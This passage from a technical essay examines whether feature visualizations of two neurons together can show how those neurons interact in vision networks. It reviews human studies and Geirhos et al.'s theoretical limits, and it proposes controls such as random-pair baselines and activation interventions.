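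To tell which situation applies, one can count the photographs that are in the top 1 percent for both neurons. If the neurons were independent, about one photograph in 10,000 would be in the top 1 percent for both, or roughly 130 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. A count near zero means the joint picture shows two alternatives. A count in the thousands means the features often occur together in the training images, so later layers could have benefited from learning something about the combination.

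### Two neurons in place of hundreds

The objective mentions two neurons, but a later unit reads many more. Their combined input can be written as a single number $r$:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(a + b + r)$$

Let $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 4 as before. With $r = -5$, this is the unit from the table, with an interaction of 3. With $r = -4$, the interaction reaches 4. When $r$ is 0 or more, the unit is always on and just adds its inputs, so the interaction is 0. When $r$ is −8 or less, the unit is always off, so the interaction is also 0. The weights on $a$ and $b$ are the same throughout. Whether the two features interact in a given photograph depends on everything else in it, and a picture optimized for $a$ and $b$ alone fixes $r$ at an arbitrary value.

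The usual reply is that looking at all the neurons wouldn't help a person either. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that understanding the long tail of channels that slightly affect an output would take hours of human work. As a compromise, the article uses non-negative matrix factorization to group channels that tend to respond together, and treats each group as one unit. A joint picture of two groups would account for more of the activity than a picture of two neurons. But these groups explain the network's behaviour on one image only, so each new image needs new groups.

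The sum also ignores position. Under the channel objective, wheels above windows score the same as wheels below them, but a car detector would respond differently to the two arrangements. The weights contain this information. *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for relative position and two for the input and output channels. Choosing one input channel and one output channel leaves a small map of where the input channel excites or inhibits the output channel. Maps for wheels and windows would show which arrangement excites the later unit more. The article uses feature visualizations as context for such maps, since the hard part is knowing which features the weights connect. The pictures label the channels, and the weights provide the evidence about how the features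 combine.

### What people learn from the pictures

All these difficulties assume that a picture of one neuron is reliable in the first place, which researchers have tested mostly on InceptionV1.

Borowski and colleagues showed people reference images for a channel and asked which of two photographs excited it strongly. The references were either feature visualizations or photographs that excite the channel. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23. People chose correctly 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations and 92 percent with reference photographs, where guessing gives 50 percent. They were also more confident with reference photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65 percent for feature visualizations and 73 percent for photographs. People with experience of neural networks did no better than people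 without.

The task somewhat favours photographs, because participants match photographs with photographs. The researchers chose it because, in practice, people need to understand how networks respond to natural inputs. But a supporter of feature visualization would say that the task misses the method's strength, which is showing which part of an image causes the response.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a channel and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square, about a sixth of the image, in each. They placed the square to lower the response as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. The 323 online participants had to say which copy excited the channel more, and each participant saw one kind of reference.

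| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimized images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |

The two figures for optimized images come from different parts of the paper. People can guess above chance without any references, perhaps because covering the main object is usually a good guess. Optimized images raise accuracy by seven or eight points and photographs by six or seven, so the supposed advantage of optimized images in showing causes did not appear. The two lead researchers also took the test and found no clear difference between the kinds of picture. Photographs beat optimized images in the earlier study but not in this one, which suggests that part of their lead came from the matching task.

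Neither study used joint pictures. Reading a joint picture is harder than either task, because the reader must recognise two features and then guess how a third unit responds to them. If nine pictures of a single channel barely help people predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, one picture of two channels can hardly support conclusions about interaction.

Larger or newer networks do not seem to solve this. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared many models in similar experiments with people and found that individual units did not become easier to understand with model size, dataset size, architecture or training scheme. The comparison left out the largest vision model of the time because its weights were not public. It also assumed that features line up with single units. If features lie along other directions, visualizing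 the sum of two neurons is no more natural than visualizing either one.

### How networks process the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs and feature visualizations, without relying on human judgment. They used the output units because we know what each one is meant to detect. A good visualization of the cat unit should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

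For every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images cause, then rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualizations scored close to 0 over the first two thirds of the network, where a cat photograph's activations were about as similar to the cat visualization's as to those of an airplane or pizza photograph. The similarity rose only in the last third.

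The low scores in the earliest layers don't mean much, because an optimized image has strange colours and textures and may still represent cats correctly. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but point out that the middle layers should detect object parts, and a useful picture of a cat should share those parts with a photograph. They suggest running the comparison on every new visualization method, though they caution that passing it wouldn't prove a method reliable. *VITAL* seems designed to do better on this kind of test, because its objective is to match the activations of reference images in several layers.

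The result undermines the natural approach of measuring interaction on the finished joint picture. If the optimized image activates the two neurons through a path that photographs don't use, the other neurons in the layer will also have unusual values. The $r$ in the formula above would then never occur in practice, and the measured interaction might be unrelated to how the neurons interact on photographs.

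Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its feature visualizations deceptive while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What a maximum can tell in principle

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues ask how much anyone could learn from a perfect visualization. A viewer gets the images with the highest and lowest possible responses, along with both response values, and has to predict the response to a new image. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee telling whether the new response is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

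Restricting the type of function helps little, since the guarantee fails even for weighted sums of several inputs. With inputs between 0 and 1, the functions $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are both highest at (1, 1) and lowest at (0, 0), with the same values there. But at (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The two extreme images show the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Full guarantees exist only for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input, and a partial guarantee exists for functions that change very slowly.

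The argument applies directly to interactions. Take three later units that read $a$ and $b$, both between 0 and 1:

| Later unit | Both | A only | B only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| $(a + b)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $0.9\max(a,b) + 0.1\min(a,b)$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

In all three cases, the later unit responds most when both neurons are at 1 and least when both are at 0, so optimizing an image for that unit, rather than for $a + b$, would give the same two pictures. The responses to A alone and B alone distinguish the cases, but they are neither maximums nor minimums.

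These statements are about worst cases. Training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, and in practice researchers look at several pictures and at photographs too. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't consider feature visualization useless. They advise using it to explore rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and combining it with other methods, including photographs, although they add that explanations based on photographs can also be manipulated.

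### Studies since 2025

Recent work has mostly refined these doubts. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts activity in regions of the human brain. For the region that specialises in faces, repeated runs reliably produced something like a face. But the run with the highest activation did not produce the clearest face, and even runs with the same random seed differed because of rounding on the graphics processor. The paper recommends looking at several runs to choose a representative picture, rather than taking the one with the highest activation.

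This is sensible for an illustration, but as evidence it has the problem that Explainable Intelligent Systems described, since choosing by eye favours whatever the viewer already expects. For pairs of neurons, it would favour runs that happened to blend nicely. Showing all the runs avoids the choice. The paper warns that the optimized inputs go beyond natural data, so conclusions about what a brain region "really encodes" may rest on quirks of the model.

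*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* points out two problems with using photographs instead: running every neuron over a large collection takes a lot of computation, and the collection may lack the informative images. Pairs would take much more computation because there are so many more of them. The paper's method, EnergyDPS, aims to picture internal units without losing information, so it addresses how well a picture represents a single unit. A better picture of $a + b$ would still come from an objective with no cross term.

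*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey of the field, reports calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could refute. It also urges care about what the presence of information inside a network proves. The claim that two neurons interact is hard to refute from a joint picture, since it is unclear what a picture of two neurons that don't interact would look like. A more testable claim is that unit $c$ responds to the two features together by more than the sum of their separate effects. Four measurements could refute it: the unit's responses to neither feature, to each alone, and to both.

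### Controls that make a combined picture usable

The easiest control is to report both neurons' responses to the finished image, each as a fraction of its solo score from a run with the same settings. This shows whether one neuron barely responds to the image, and it gives actual values in place of the bounds of 38 and 52 percent above. Repeating the run from several starting images shows how much the fractions vary.

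Random pairs provide a baseline for the fractions. A researcher could draw 99 random pairs from the same layer, run them with the same settings, and rank the chosen pair among them. If channels 476 and 460, with their 73 percent, ranked 50th out of 100, their good blend would not distinguish them from random pairs. For interpolations, rows between random pairs show how smooth the shared parts make any row.

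The equivalent for a faceted picture is a random probe. To make one, researchers mix the face photographs with the ordinary ones, split them at random into two groups, and train a probe to tell the groups apart. Its weights have no theme, and rescaling them to the length of the real probe's weights keeps the strength comparable. If several random probes change the picture as much as the face probe does, the change has little to do with faces. If only the real probe produces faces, the theme at least comes from the probe's direction, and measuring the neuron's response to the picture then shows whether the neuron responds to that theme.

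Photographs can be used to check for interaction as well as appearance. Sorting them into four groups by whether $a$ and $b$ are high or low, then averaging $c$ in each group, gives the four terms of $I$. But photographs with both features may also share a third. For instance, photographs with wheels and windows usually contain a road, and the road could be what excites $c$.

Changing the activations directly avoids this.

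1. Choose a later unit $c$ and a few hundred ordinary photographs.
2. Find a high and a low response for each of the two neurons that actually occur in photographs, such as the levels that the top 1 percent and the middle photograph reach.
3. For each photograph, run the network up to the neurons' layer. Then set $a$ and $b$ to each of the four combinations of high and low, leave every other activation alone, and run the remaining layers.
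4. Calculate $I$ for each photograph, and look at the spread as well as the average.

Step 4 matters because the interaction depends on $r$. If four photographs put the unit from the earlier formula at $r$ = −5, −10, 0 and 5, their interactions are 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the average, 0.75, matches none of them. For a whole channel, step 3 should copy the full grid of responses from another photograph, because setting every position to one number creates a pattern that no image produces. In their check on CLIP, Goh's team raised one neuron at a time on a blank image, which tests a neuron's influence but can't detect an interaction.

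An intervention may set the two neurons to values they never take together, or never take together alongside the layer's other activations. Sorted photographs give natural values, but other features vary along with them. A positive $I$ from both methods is therefore much stronger evidence of an interaction than a positive $I$ from one. If only the intervention gives a positive $I$, the network probably responds to the combination in a way that ordinary images rarely bring out. If only the photographs do, the more likely cause is a third feature that occurs with the other two.
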